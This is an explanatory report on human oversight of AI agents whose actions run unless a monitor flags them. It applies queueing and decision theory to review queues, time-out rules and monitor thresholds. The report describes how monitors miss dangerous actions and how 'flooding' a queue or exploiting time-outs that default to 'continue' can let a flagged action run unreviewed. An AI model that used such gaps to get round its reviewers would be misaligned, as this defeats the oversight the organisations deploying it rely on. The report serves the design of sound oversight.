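# Human review capacity when AI agent actions run unless flagged

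## What it means for agent actions to run by default

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. An *agent action* is one act in that loop, such as running a command, changing a file, sending an email or paying a bill. Most actions are harmless but a few could do real damage, so whoever deploys an agent has to decide which actions go ahead and on whose authority.

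One way to supervise an agent is the *approval prompt*, which halts the agent until a person says yes or no. The opposite is to let actions *run by default*, so that the agent carries out each one unless something stops it, usually a *monitor*. A monitor is an automated check, often itself an AI model, that assesses each action and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Sending an action to a person is called a *flag*, and the flagged actions waiting for someone form the *review queue*. People then review a very small part of what the agents do, and the safety of the arrangement is limited by whether they can review that part properly and in time.

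### A coding agent and an expense system

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before it ran most commands or changed files. Terminal sessions on every plan now start by default in auto mode, where actions run unless flagged. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch in August.

A case in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, adapted from the company's incident log, shows how auto mode differs from approval prompts. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. With approval prompts, the agent stops at that command until the user answers. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the command goes through checks in a fixed order. The user's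 own rules apply first. Read-only actions and edits inside the working directory then run immediately, with a few exceptions, and almost everything else goes to a second model, the classifier, before it runs. The classifier is meant to block this deletion because the request was vague, the loss would be permanent and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent receives the reason and looks for another way, while the user gets a notice and can approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return.

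The payment case comes from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and expense claims. Its Policy Agent compares each expense with the customer's written policy, the receipt and the merchant data, and recommends approval, review or rejection. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* explains how a customer can let the agent approve some expenses by itself, such as those clearly within policy and under $1,000, and send the rest to human reviewers. The agent's action in this case is the approval. Ramp may turn on automatic approval from the start for new businesses that keep the standard workflows. In its marketing, Ramp claims that 10–15% of transactions still need a person's judgement.

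Stripe, a payments company, launched its wallet for agents in April 2026 with customer approval required for every purchase, rather than letting purchases run by default. To buy something, an agent creates a spend request, and it receives a one-time means of payment only after the customer approves. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* described plans to add spending limits and to allow purchases without approval.

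### The four design choices

Four choices determine how much people can oversee: what is checked, whether the check comes before or after the action, who checks, and what happens when nobody answers. Customers make many of these choices, often by filling in a form. HiveMQ, whose software connects industrial machines, lets customers build agents that act on the machines' data. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent executes every action immediately without asking for approval. A customer who wants more oversight can assign actions to three "lanes". Autonomous actions, such as logging a reading, run without approval. Supervised actions, such as changing an alarm threshold, wait a while for a reply. Controlled actions, such as stopping a production line, need explicit approval.

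The customer's settings determine which actions are checked. In HiveMQ, the customer can set a condition, such as having the agent ask only when its confidence is below 0.85. The model produces that confidence figure itself, alongside its plan, so an agent that is wrong but confident will skip the review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs approval only for actions that go outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and edit certain files but cannot reach the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. A reviewer agent examined the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way in 4 of those cases and stopped and asked the user in the other 3.

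Whether a check can safely come after the action depends on the *reversal window*, the time within which someone can still stop or undo the action without too much effort or harm. Anthropic lets edits inside a project skip the classifier partly because version control keeps the old text. HiveMQ suggests asking how long it takes to restore the previous state, and whether anything outside the platform will act on the result first. An email to a customer fails the second test as soon as it is sent. A card purchase is only partly reversible, because a Ramp reviewer can ask the employee to repay it but the shop already has the money. The law sometimes limits the choice of when to check. Medicare, the American public health insurer, must pay claims promptly.

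A single line in a settings file can determine who reviews an agent's requests. When approvals are on, a Codex user can set the reviewer to "user", the default, or to "auto_review", which sends eligible requests to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a swap of reviewers that gives the main agent no new permissions. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced automated review partly because of *approval fatigue*, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up, until approval becomes a habit. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

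The *time-out rule*, the easiest of the four to overlook, decides what happens to a flagged action that nobody reviews in time. HiveMQ offers three rules: "continue" runs the action as if a person had approved it, "skip" passes over it for the current cycle, and "reject" cancels it. The platform checks for a setting on the action first, then on its lane, then on the agent as a whole. If it finds none, it applies a built-in rule that the customer cannot change, which is to continue after five minutes. HiveMQ describes the controlled lane as one where an unanswered action does not run, but it also tells customers to set "reject" there. Under the platform's lookup order, a customer who chooses the controlled lane but leaves the time-out fields unset could find that unanswered actions run anyway. For agents that work overnight, one of HiveMQ's suggestions is a short time-out followed by "continue"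 for actions that tolerate it, which amounts to running them by default after a delay.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that without a time-out, agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are away. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, and watching the length of the queue. Automated monitors can also fail to return a verdict, and when Claude Code's classifier does, the action does not run. Codex reports a reviewer's time-out to the main agent separately from a denial, with a note that a time-out alone does not prove the action unsafe.

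EU law leaves most of these settings open. Article 14 of the AI Act (amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This includes being able to stay alert to over-reliance on the output, override it and stop the system. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

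### Error rates and a running example

Three numbers determine what arrives in the review queue. The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are dangerous. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags or blocks. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor or a person lets through. Many monitors give each action a risk score and flag actions that score above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate and raises the false positive rate.

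The running example is an organisation whose agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. Its monitor checks every action, with a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, the rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode classifier. Claude Code blocks the actions its classifier flags, but the monitor in this example sends them to a person instead.

| Actions per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
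|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,590 | 99,990 |
| All | about 408 | about 99,592 | 100,000 |

The monitor raises about 408 flags each day, and about 8 of them, or 2%, are real. Most are false alarms because the 0.4% false positive rate applies to 99,990 harmless actions, while only 10 actions are dangerous. The monitor also misses 1.7 dangerous actions each day, which never enter the review queue. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to review an *audit sample*, a set of items drawn at random whether or not the monitor flagged them.

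At two minutes per flag, one person can review 240 flags in an eight-hour day. Reviewing all the day's flags takes 13.6 hours. *Utilisation*, the work that arrives divided by the work the reviewers can do in the same time, is 1.7 with one reviewer and 0.85 with two.

The base rate, the two-minute review time and the volume of actions are all assumptions. Changing the base rate has little effect on the workload but a large effect on the share of flags that are real. With 100 dangerous actions a day instead of 10, the flags rise only to about 483, but 17% of them are real. With one dangerous action a day, the reviewer still faces about 400 flags, and roughly one in 480 is real. Changing the review time affects the workload but not the share of flags that are real. At one minute a flag, one person could review 480 flags a day and just about keep up with the 408 raised.

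In practice, the number of flags could be much lower than in the example. Scaled up to 100,000 actions a day, OpenAI's snapshot implies 70 denials, about a sixth of the example's flags, and only 30 occasions on which Codex stops for the user. If people had to answer every request to leave the sandbox, the same scaling gives 7,200 approval prompts a day, enough to occupy thirty full-time reviewers at two minutes each.

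With one reviewer, the outcome also depends heavily on the time-out rule. Suppose the reviewer never makes a mistake and takes flags in random order. They reach 59% of the queue, and so about 5 of the 8 real flags. If unreviewed flagged actions run, the other 3.4 dangerous actions go ahead along with the 1.7 that the monitor missed, so about half of the day's dangerous actions get through. If the organisation refuses unreviewed flagged actions instead, only the 1.7 get through, but it also refuses about 165 harmless actions a day. Anyone who wanted a particular action to get through would have a reason to make the queue longer. *Flooding* means raising the number of flags on purpose, so that reviewers overlook or never reach the one that matters.

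Reid and colleagues call this condition oversight saturation, in which agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. They recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer in advance and, whenever the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. For the organisation in the example, that means hiring a second reviewer or limiting its agents to fewer than 59,000 actions a day.

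## Queueing theory: when a review queue falls behind

Two reviewers have enough hours for the 408 flags a day in the running example, with 15% of their time to spare. Flags still wait, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates how long they wait and how fast the wait grows with the load. It began with Agner Krarup Erlang's work on the Copenhagen telephone exchange, and call centres still use his formulas to plan staffing.

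*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to estimate the human caseload from a monitor's error rates before they choose a policy. In the running example, 408 flags arrive over an eight-hour day, or 51 an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag can handle 30 an hour.

### Several reviewers and one queue

In the standard model, M/M/c, a number of reviewers serve a single queue in order of arrival. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) uses a model of this kind for tasks that an AI system passes to human experts, and Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, uses M/M/c for actions that an agent may not take without a person's approval. The model needs three quantities:

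- the arrival rate $\lambda$, the number of flags per hour (51)
- the service rate $\mu$, the number of flags one reviewer can handle per hour (30)
- the number of reviewers $c$ (2)

Utilisation is $\rho = \lambda/(c\mu)$, or 85%. The two Ms stand for "memoryless". Flags arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), so knowing the time since the last flag doesn't help predict when the next will come. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long.

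A flag has to wait if it arrives when every reviewer is busy. The Erlang C formula gives the probability of that, writing $a$ for $\lambda/\mu$:

$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}$$

For two reviewers this simplifies to $2\rho^2/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.78 in the example. The mean wait, counting the flags that do not wait at all, is

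$$W_q = \frac{C}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

The denominator is the spare capacity, here 60 − 51 = 9 flags an hour, so the mean wait is 0.78/9 of an hour, or about 5 minutes.

| Flags per hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 | 85% | 78% | 5.2 minutes |
| 56.1 (10% more) | 2 | 93.5% | 90% | 13.9 minutes |
| 60.2 (18% more) | 2 | over 100% | every flag, eventually | grows without limit |
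| 51 | 3 | 57% | 31% | 29 seconds |
| 153 | 6 | 85% | 62% | 1.4 minutes |

Ten percent more flags nearly triples the wait because it uses up more than half of the spare capacity, which falls from 9 flags an hour to 3.9. Slower reviews also reduce spare capacity. If each review took 12 seconds longer, the mean wait would rise to about 15 minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses this effect in a rule for how carefully to check an AI's draft. Spending more time on one draft lowers the chance of an undetected error but delays every other task in the queue, so the reviewer should weigh the two.

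At the same utilisation, flags wait less time when the team is larger. Six reviewers sharing 153 flags an hour are as busy as two reviewers with 51, but their flags wait 1.4 minutes instead of 5.2, because all six are less likely to be busy at once. Three departments with two reviewers each could therefore shorten waits by sharing a queue, provided that each reviewer can judge the others' flags. Even in larger teams, though, flags are much more likely to wait near full load. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) plots the chance of waiting for teams of 6, 10 and 15 physicians, and for all three it stays modest below 80% utilisation and then climbs steeply.

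These averages describe a queue that has reached a steady state, which by a standard estimate takes around 3 hours at 85% utilisation and 15 hours at 93.5%. A team would do better than the 14 minutes in the table, at least for the first part of the day, if it started each morning with an empty queue instead of the previous day's backlog.

### Bursts, shared causes and empty desks

Independent arrivals are the least realistic assumption for AI agents, because an agent can attempt dozens of actions in a minute and then sit idle for hours. *Form Without Function* (2026) tested the assumption on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using 545,833 gaps between posts by the 100 most active agents. About a quarter of the gaps were shorter than a second, with long idle periods in between. The test firmly rejected a Poisson process. Pooling agents that post at different speeds would produce some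 of this pattern even if each agent posted at random, so the result is weaker evidence about individual agents. The data also cover posts rather than actions flagged for review.

Commercial usage is uneven too. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of traffic on a large platform for general-purpose agents, comprising 11.7 million requests to the underlying models. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. Half of the tasks that users started within a session came within 82 seconds of the previous one, but 1% came more than eight hours later. The busiest 5% of sessions produced 56% of all requests. If flags are similarly concentrated, a small share of sessions could fill most of a review queue.

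When many independent agents feed one queue, their separate bursts tend to even out and the combined stream looks more like a Poisson process. This doesn't happen when the bursts have a common cause, such as a model update or a broken tool, which can lead hundreds of agents to attempt the same flagged action within minutes. Security teams that review intrusion alerts face the same problem. According to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), the volume and variability of alerts often exceed what analysts can handle, which leads to backlogs and missed incidents. The paper tries to forecast the surges.

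Kingman's approximation, published in 1961, shows how much variability matters. For a single reviewer it is

$$W_q \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2}\cdot\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the mean review time. The middle term measures variability. In it, $c_a$ is the standard deviation of the gaps between flags divided by their mean, and $c_s$ is the same ratio for review times. In the memoryless model both equal 1, so the term equals 1 and drops out. A common extension to several reviewers multiplies the M/M/c wait by the same term. If the gaps between flags were twice as variable, with $c_a$ = 2, the mean wait for the two reviewers would go from 5 minutes to 13 without a single extra flag. If flags arrived as before but every review took exactly two minutes, it would halve to 2.6 minutes.

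Kingman's formula still treats the gaps between flags as independent, so it understates the wait when one burst makes another likely. For a single large burst, subtraction works better. Suppose a broken tool doubles the flags for one hour. Then 102 arrive, the two reviewers clear 60, and 42 are left over. With spare capacity of 9 flags an hour, the reviewers need almost five hours to clear the backlog. Three reviewers would have 12 left over and would clear them in under 20 minutes.

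The model also assumes that reviewers are always available. Zheng and colleagues found that tasks started by agents, 36% of the total, were spread much more evenly over the day than tasks started by people. If the 408 flags arrived evenly around the clock while the reviewers worked eight hours a day, 272 would be waiting in the morning. With new flags still arriving at 17 an hour, the reviewers would need more than six hours to catch up.

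Reviewers often have other work. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates software teams whose developers supervise agents, resolve the problems the agents cannot, and write code in the remaining time. Supervising each agent takes developer time, which limits how many agents a team can add. None of the formulas here account for reviewers who perform worse under load. Similarly, *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum) describes traditional call-centre models as valuable but fundamentally limited, because so much depends on how customers and employees behave.

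### Ten minutes to answer

Individual waits vary a lot around the mean, so some flags can wait longer than a 10-minute time-out even when the mean wait is 5 minutes. The same model gives the share that do.

Suppose a flag arrives when both reviewers are busy. The chance that exactly $n$ other flags are already waiting is $(1-\rho)\rho^n$. While the queue is occupied, the reviewers finish flags at a combined rate of $c\mu$, so the new flag has to wait for $n+1$ of these completions, each taking an exponentially distributed time. Adding up a random number of such times, with these probabilities, gives another exponential distribution, whose rate is $c\mu(1-\rho)$, or $c\mu-\lambda$. Multiplying by the chance of having to wait at all gives

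$$P(W > t) = C\,e^{-(c\mu-\lambda)t}$$

At 51 flags an hour, the share of flags whose review has not begun after ten minutes (a sixth of an hour) is 0.78 × $e^{-1.5}$, or 17%. With 10% more flags, it rises to 0.90 × $e^{-0.65}$, or 47%. At the original load, 25% of flags have not received an answer after ten minutes.

The effect on safety depends on the time-out rule. These figures again assume that reviewers never make a mistake and that all the extra flags are harmless. If timed-out actions run, 17% of the 8.3 flagged dangerous actions go ahead unreviewed. Together with the 1.7 that the monitor misses, about 3.1 of the day's 10 dangerous actions get through. With 10% more flags, 5.6 get through. If the system refuses timed-out actions instead, only the 1.7 get through at either load, but it also refuses 70 harmless actions each day at the original load and 208 at the higher one.

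The time limit also makes a big difference. Under HiveMQ's built-in five-minute limit, two reviewers at 85% utilisation would leave 37% of flags still waiting when the flagged actions ran.

### What happens to expired flags

The formula above assumes that expired flags stay in the queue and that reviewers still spend two minutes on each, even though the action has already run or the system has already refused it. Reviewing expired flags delays the ones behind them, which then expire as well.

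Call centres do not have this problem because callers hang up. *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers* (Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman, 2002) analyses the simplest model of this behaviour, now usually called Erlang A (A for abandonment). Each caller has a limit to their patience, drawn from an exponential distribution, and leaves when the wait reaches it. *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers* (Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2005) compares waits with and without abandonment at a centre with 50 staff, 48 one-minute calls arriving each minute, and callers who will wait two minutes on average. The mean wait is 20.8 seconds without abandonment (the Erlang C model) and 3.7 seconds with it, although only 3.1% of callers hang up. Cutting the number of calls by 3.1% without abandonment would reduce the wait only to 8.8 seconds. Abandonment reduces it more because callers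 leave when the queue is long.

Unlike callers, review flags usually share a fixed deadline. The table gives the proportion of flags that expire before review starts, for each of the two reviewers under three versions of the model.

| Flags per hour | Expired flags stay in the queue | Erlang A, deadlines averaging 10 minutes | Removed at exactly 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 17% | 12% | 3% |
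| 56.1 | 47% | 15% | 5% |
| 60.2 | all, eventually | 17% | 8% |

Removing expired flags cuts the share from 17% to 3% at the original load, and the queue no longer grows without limit when arrivals exceed capacity. The Erlang A figures are higher than those for a fixed deadline because, with exponential patience, many flags expire within a minute or two. The fixed-deadline figures in the last column are the better guide for an organisation with a single time-out setting. At 51 flags an hour, about 0.25 dangerous actions a day run if the system allows actions that time out, or 12 harmless ones are refused if it blocks them.

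A review queue can be stable even while reviewers miss dangerous actions. When a caller hangs up, the call centre has nothing left to handle, but a dangerous action that times out may still run. If timed-out actions run, it makes sense to move expired flags to a separate list instead of deleting them, and to check that list while someone can still reverse the damage. Managers also need to count the expired flags. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn point out that a call centre that tracks only the waits of callers it serves will get its best score by answering the newest call first. Similarly, a review team that tracked only the waits of flags it reviewed could report short waits while its oldest flags expired.

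An agent may also retry an action that was refused after a time-out, and the retry may raise another flag. Suppose expired flags stay in the queue and agents retry each timed-out action once. At the original load, 17% of flags expire, so retries raise arrivals from 51 to almost 60 an hour, which is all that the two reviewers can handle. The longer queue then causes more time-outs and more retries, until it grows without limit. If expired flags were removed, the same retry policy would add only about 3% to the load.

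### Reviewing urgent flags first

Under priority service, reviewers take urgent flags first but finish any review they have already started. If urgent flags use a share $\rho_1$ of total capacity, their mean wait is $C/(c\mu(1-\rho_1))$. The mean wait for other flags is $1/(1-\rho)$ times as long.

If a fifth of the flags in the example are urgent and are reviewed first, they wait 56 seconds on average and the rest wait 6.3 minutes. With 10% more flags, the urgent ones wait 67 seconds and the others 17 minutes. In both cases the overall average wait is the same as it would be without priority, because priority only shifts waiting from urgent flags to the others. Urgent flags still have a short wait when the total load exceeds capacity, as long as there are not too many of them.

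Reviewing urgent flags first requires a way to identify them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how security teams try to rank alerts by model so that analysts start with the most valuable investigations, though several of the ranking methods it surveys had been tried only in simulations. A poor ranking can be worse than none. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, replayed 1.59 million alerts in about 47,000 groups and assumed that analysts could review a quarter of them each hour. The model's ranking kept only 6.0% of the groups linked to labelled attack events, compared with 42.4% for a ranking by alert counts alone and an expected 25% or so for random selection. The model was given only alert signatures and rough counts, so the result shouldn't be generalised to rankings based on fuller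 information. Still, an organisation that refuses or ignores the bottom of its queue should first test its ranking against a simple rule.

An action's reversal window is easier to establish than its risk. Reviewers could start with the flagged actions whose windows close soonest and leave for later an edit that version control can still undo next week. Whoever sets up the agent would have to record a window for each type of action.

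### Tying the wait to the reversal window

SARC, Besanson's design for controlling agents while they run, requires each rule that sends an action to a person to state the action's reversal window, the time in which it can still be undone. If the expected wait for review is longer than the window, review is too slow to count as oversight, however careful the reviewers are. If nobody can deal with a request within the window, the system refuses the action. Besanson argues that allowing it instead would switch the rule off just when the load is high: "Escalation without a bound is not human oversight; it is deferred autonomy."

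One of Besanson's examples starts from Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An agent that places purchase orders must stop at any order of €50,000 or more and wait up to 600 seconds for a procurement manager. The manager can approve, deny or change the order, and a changed order goes through the checks again. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the system denies the order. The organisation chooses the amount and the time limit, which the Act does not specify.

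Comparing the mean wait with the window is too lenient a test, as Besanson's simulation shows. The simulation has two human operators who average six minutes per review and are busy about 42% of the time. The M/M/c formula gives a mean wait of roughly 77 seconds, well inside the ten-minute window. But if review times are exponential, as the model assumes, 19% of reviews would take longer than ten minutes even if they started immediately. Including the wait, about a quarter of requests would not be answered in time. A better test would limit the share of requests that go unanswered within the window.

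When the wait is too long, Besanson suggests adding operators, blocking that type of action, or tightening the condition so that the agent asks earlier. Besanson acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that tightening the condition also sends more requests to the queue, which can make the wait longer. It helps only if asking earlier gives the operator much more time. Where to set the condition when reviewer time is scarce is a question for decision theory.

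### What refusal costs

Refusing flagged actions when their review times out keeps them from running unreviewed, but it makes legitimate work depend on the reviewers. When the queue is full, harmless actions that expire are refused too. Someone who floods the queue can no longer get a flagged action through by waiting, but they can still stop other people's work.

In the running example, the monitor flags only 0.4% of harmless actions, but those flags affect a much larger share of tasks. If a typical task involves 50 actions, and flags fall on them independently, about 18% of harmless tasks will contain at least one flagged action. With no reviewers on duty, all of those tasks would run into a refusal. Two reviewers at the original load reduce the share of harmless tasks that meet a refusal to about 3%, or under 1% if expired flags leave the queue.

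How much a refusal damages a task depends on the software. In Connic, a platform for running agents, a time-out makes the whole run fail by default. Customers can instead let the run continue, and the agent then receives a rejection message and has to find another way. Permit.io's gateway, which controls agents' access to tools, returns an error to the agent after a rejection or a time-out, according to the documentation page *human in the loop*. Codex users can recover from some refusals by picking a recently denied action and approving that exact action for one retry. OpenAI notes that the retry still goes through automated review.

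Refusal is not always the safe choice either. An agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new system may do more harm by stopping than by finishing. Some actions, such as cutting off an intruder's access, are protective, and refusing them after a time-out would leave the danger in place. Besanson's design treats refusal as the fail-safe in every case. The simulation results list violations, requests for review and added delay, but not the number of legitimate orders lost to time-outs, which an organisation would want to know when choosing between the two rules.

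### Sending fewer flags to the queue

One way to reduce refusals is to have agents attempt fewer actions that need review. Besanson proposes telling the agent the rules in advance so that it can plan around them, and argues that when a queue is saturated, halving the flags this way helps more than hiring reviewers. In the running example, halving the flags cuts the mean wait to 26 seconds, about the same as adding a third reviewer would. The checks still have to stay in place because the agent can be wrong about which rules apply.

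Another way is to cap the load, and Reid and colleagues would set a separate cap for each level of risk. The queueing model helps to choose the cap. If expired flags stay in the queue and at most 5% of flags may wait longer than ten minutes, the two reviewers can take about 44 flags an hour between them, or 22 each. This is well below the 30 an hour that each could process if flags arrived at a perfectly steady rate.

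Any fixed team will eventually reach its limit if the load keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) shows that a load growing by a constant percentage each year overtakes a review capacity that grows by a constant amount, however large the initial margin. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays the limit by only 2.6 years. At that rate, the running example's two reviewers would reach full utilisation in about seven months, and three reviewers in a little over two years. Naito's argument concerns fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit work and the institution cannot control how much arrives. An organisation that runs its own agents can limit them to the pace its reviewers can sustain.

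## Decision theory: choosing which actions to flag when reviewer time is limited

An organisation can change how many flags reach its reviewers by moving the monitor's threshold. A lower threshold flags more dangerous actions but also more harmless ones, so reviewers who are short of time may find fewer of the dangerous actions than before. The organisation can use decision theory to set the threshold by weighing the reviewer time each flag takes against the harm the review is likely to prevent.

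### With enough reviewers

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle: weight the cost of each possible mistake by its probability, and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. For an agent action, the options are to let it run or to send it to a person. The choice depends on four quantities:

- $p$, the probability that the action is dangerous
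- $H$, the harm it does if it is dangerous and runs
- $q$, the chance that a review prevents the harm
- $k$, the cost of the review, including the delay to the agent's work

Letting the action run costs $pH$ on average. Reviewing it costs $k$ and leaves an average harm of $p(1-q)H$. The monitor should therefore flag the action when

$$p\,q\,H > k$$

Suppose each dangerous action does $10,000 of damage and reviewers recognise every one they see. A review costs $3, with $2 for two minutes of a reviewer's time and $1 for the delay. The monitor should then flag any action with more than a 0.03% chance of being dangerous. If reviewers recognised only half of the dangerous actions they saw, the threshold would double to 0.06%.

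### With a fixed number of reviews

Now suppose the reviewers have only $T$ minutes a day. The organisation wants the set of reviews with the largest total of $pqH-k$ that fits into $T$. The standard method is to replace the time limit with a price $s$ on each minute of review, and to raise the price until the reviews still worth doing just fit. At a given price, each action can be judged separately. If its review takes $t$ minutes, the monitor should flag it when

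$$p\,q\,H > k + s\,t$$

The extra cost $s$ is called a *shadow price*. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which is about rationing an AI model's slower reasoning rather than human time, defines it as the penalty for spending one more unit of the budget. Here, $s$ represents the harm that the same minute of review could have prevented elsewhere. If the reviewers have time to spare, $s$ is zero and the rule is the same as with unlimited reviewers.

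Rearranging gives $(pqH-k)/t > s$. The organisation should therefore rank actions by the harm that a minute of review prevents, after costs, and review them from the highest down until the day's reviewer time runs out. The shadow price $s$ is the value per minute at that point.

Ranking is not always optimal. As Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, choosing among cases of different lengths is a knapsack problem, so a slightly different selection may fill the time better. Ranking loses at most the value of the first flag that no longer fits, which is very little when reviews take two minutes each and there are hundreds in a day.

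Ranking also works when nobody knows in advance how many reviewers will be available. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, prove this for settings such as a bank's fraud team, where each investigator takes one case. Earlier places in the queue are more likely to get an investigator, so moving a less valuable case ahead of a more valuable one can never raise the expected total value. A fixed threshold would need resetting whenever the number of investigators changed.

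Flags arrive through the day, so reviewers cannot rank the full list in the morning. They can estimate the shadow price from previous days and review any flag whose value per minute exceeds it. *Queue & AI* derives a similar price from congestion, setting it equal to the extra waiting caused by using one more unit of human attention. Waits grow quickly near full load, so $T$ should be the amount of work reviewers can sustain, which is less than their hours on duty.

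### Two settings of one monitor

Anthropic published error rates for the Claude Code classifier with its quick first stage alone and with both stages. The results below apply these rates to the running example, treating them as a sensitive and a strict setting of one monitor. The example has 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, and two reviewers who can read 480 flags.

| | Sensitive | Strict |
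|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Flags per day | about 8,500 | about 408 |
| Dangerous actions among the flags | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Flags reviewed | 480 | 408 |
| Dangerous actions found | 0.5 | 8.3 |

The sensitive setting flags one more dangerous action a day than the strict setting, but the reviewers see fewer than 6% of its flags. They find about one dangerous action every two days, compared with eight a day under the strict setting. The organisation would need 32 reviewers for the sensitive setting to match the strict one.

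The comparison assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, that no flag expires before someone reads it, and that reviewers pick flags at random. If reviewers missed a fixed share of dangerous actions, both results would fall by the same proportion. The assumption that they pick at random matters much more, and it puts the sensitive setting at a disadvantage.

The shadow price also depends on the number of reviewers. If a dangerous action causes $10,000 of harm, an average flag from the strict setting has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, so reviewing it prevents about $203 of harm at a cost of $3. With one reviewer, 168 of these flags go unread each day, and another minute of review would be worth about $100. With two reviewers, no flags go unread, so the shadow price is zero.

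### Ranking the flags

Suppose the sensitive monitor gives each flag a risk score and reviewers start with the highest. A common measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous flag scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. If the scores of dangerous and harmless flags follow bell curves of equal width, reviewers would find the following in 480 reviews:

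| AUROC within the flags | Dangerous actions found per day |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 7.2 |
| 0.98 | 8.5 |
| 1 (perfect) | 9.3 |

Even a moderately good ranking finds six times as many dangerous actions as random selection. But the ranking has to be very good, with an AUROC of almost 0.98, for the sensitive setting to match the strict one.

The AUROC can also mislead, because it reflects the whole ranking and reviewers only read the top. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove that it corresponds to the share of errors found, averaged over every possible review budget from 0% to 100%. They compared two ways to rank a language model's answers to maths problems: the model's own yes-or-no judgement of each answer, and a probe trained on the model's internal activations. For one model on a set of school-level problems, they could not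 establish a difference in AUROC, but when only 5% of answers were reviewed, reviewers using the probe's ranking would find 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Two people facing 8,500 flags can review about 5.6% of them, so the organisation should test its ranking at that budget. Gulati and Wunder assume that nobody tries to manipulate the scores.

A ranking by danger alone leaves out $q$, the chance that a review helps. Park and colleagues tested how much this matters on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. They ranked one queue by the risk that an answer was wrong, and the other by that risk multiplied by the error's severity and how easily a reviewer could correct it. With 20% of answers reviewed, almost all the reviewed answers in both queues were wrong. But about 43 of the errors reviewed in the risk-only queue could be corrected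 from the available evidence, compared with about 102 in the other.

However, the second queue left more severity-weighted error unreviewed overall, and it never reached overstated scope, a type of error that is hard to correct. Agent actions are easier in this respect because a reviewer can refuse a dangerous action without knowing how to fix it, so their $q$ depends mainly on whether the reviewer recognises the danger and answers in time.

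### A cheap filter before a careful one

The strict setting provides a way to rank the sensitive setting's flags. Claude Code's classifier runs a quick filter on each action it receives, then reasons carefully about the ones the filter flags. In the running example, one action in 10,000 is dangerous before filtering, compared with about one in 900 of those the quick filter flags and one in 49 of those still flagged after the careful check.

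The careful check removes about 8,100 flags that reviewers would otherwise spend 270 hours reading, but it also misses one dangerous action.

Running the careful check on every action would be wasteful. If it took 20 times the resources of the quick check, checking all 100,000 actions carefully would take the equivalent of 2 million quick checks. Using the quick check first to filter the actions would reduce the total to about 270,000. Similarly, human review takes the most resources of the three checks, so reviewers should get only the actions that the other two cannot settle.

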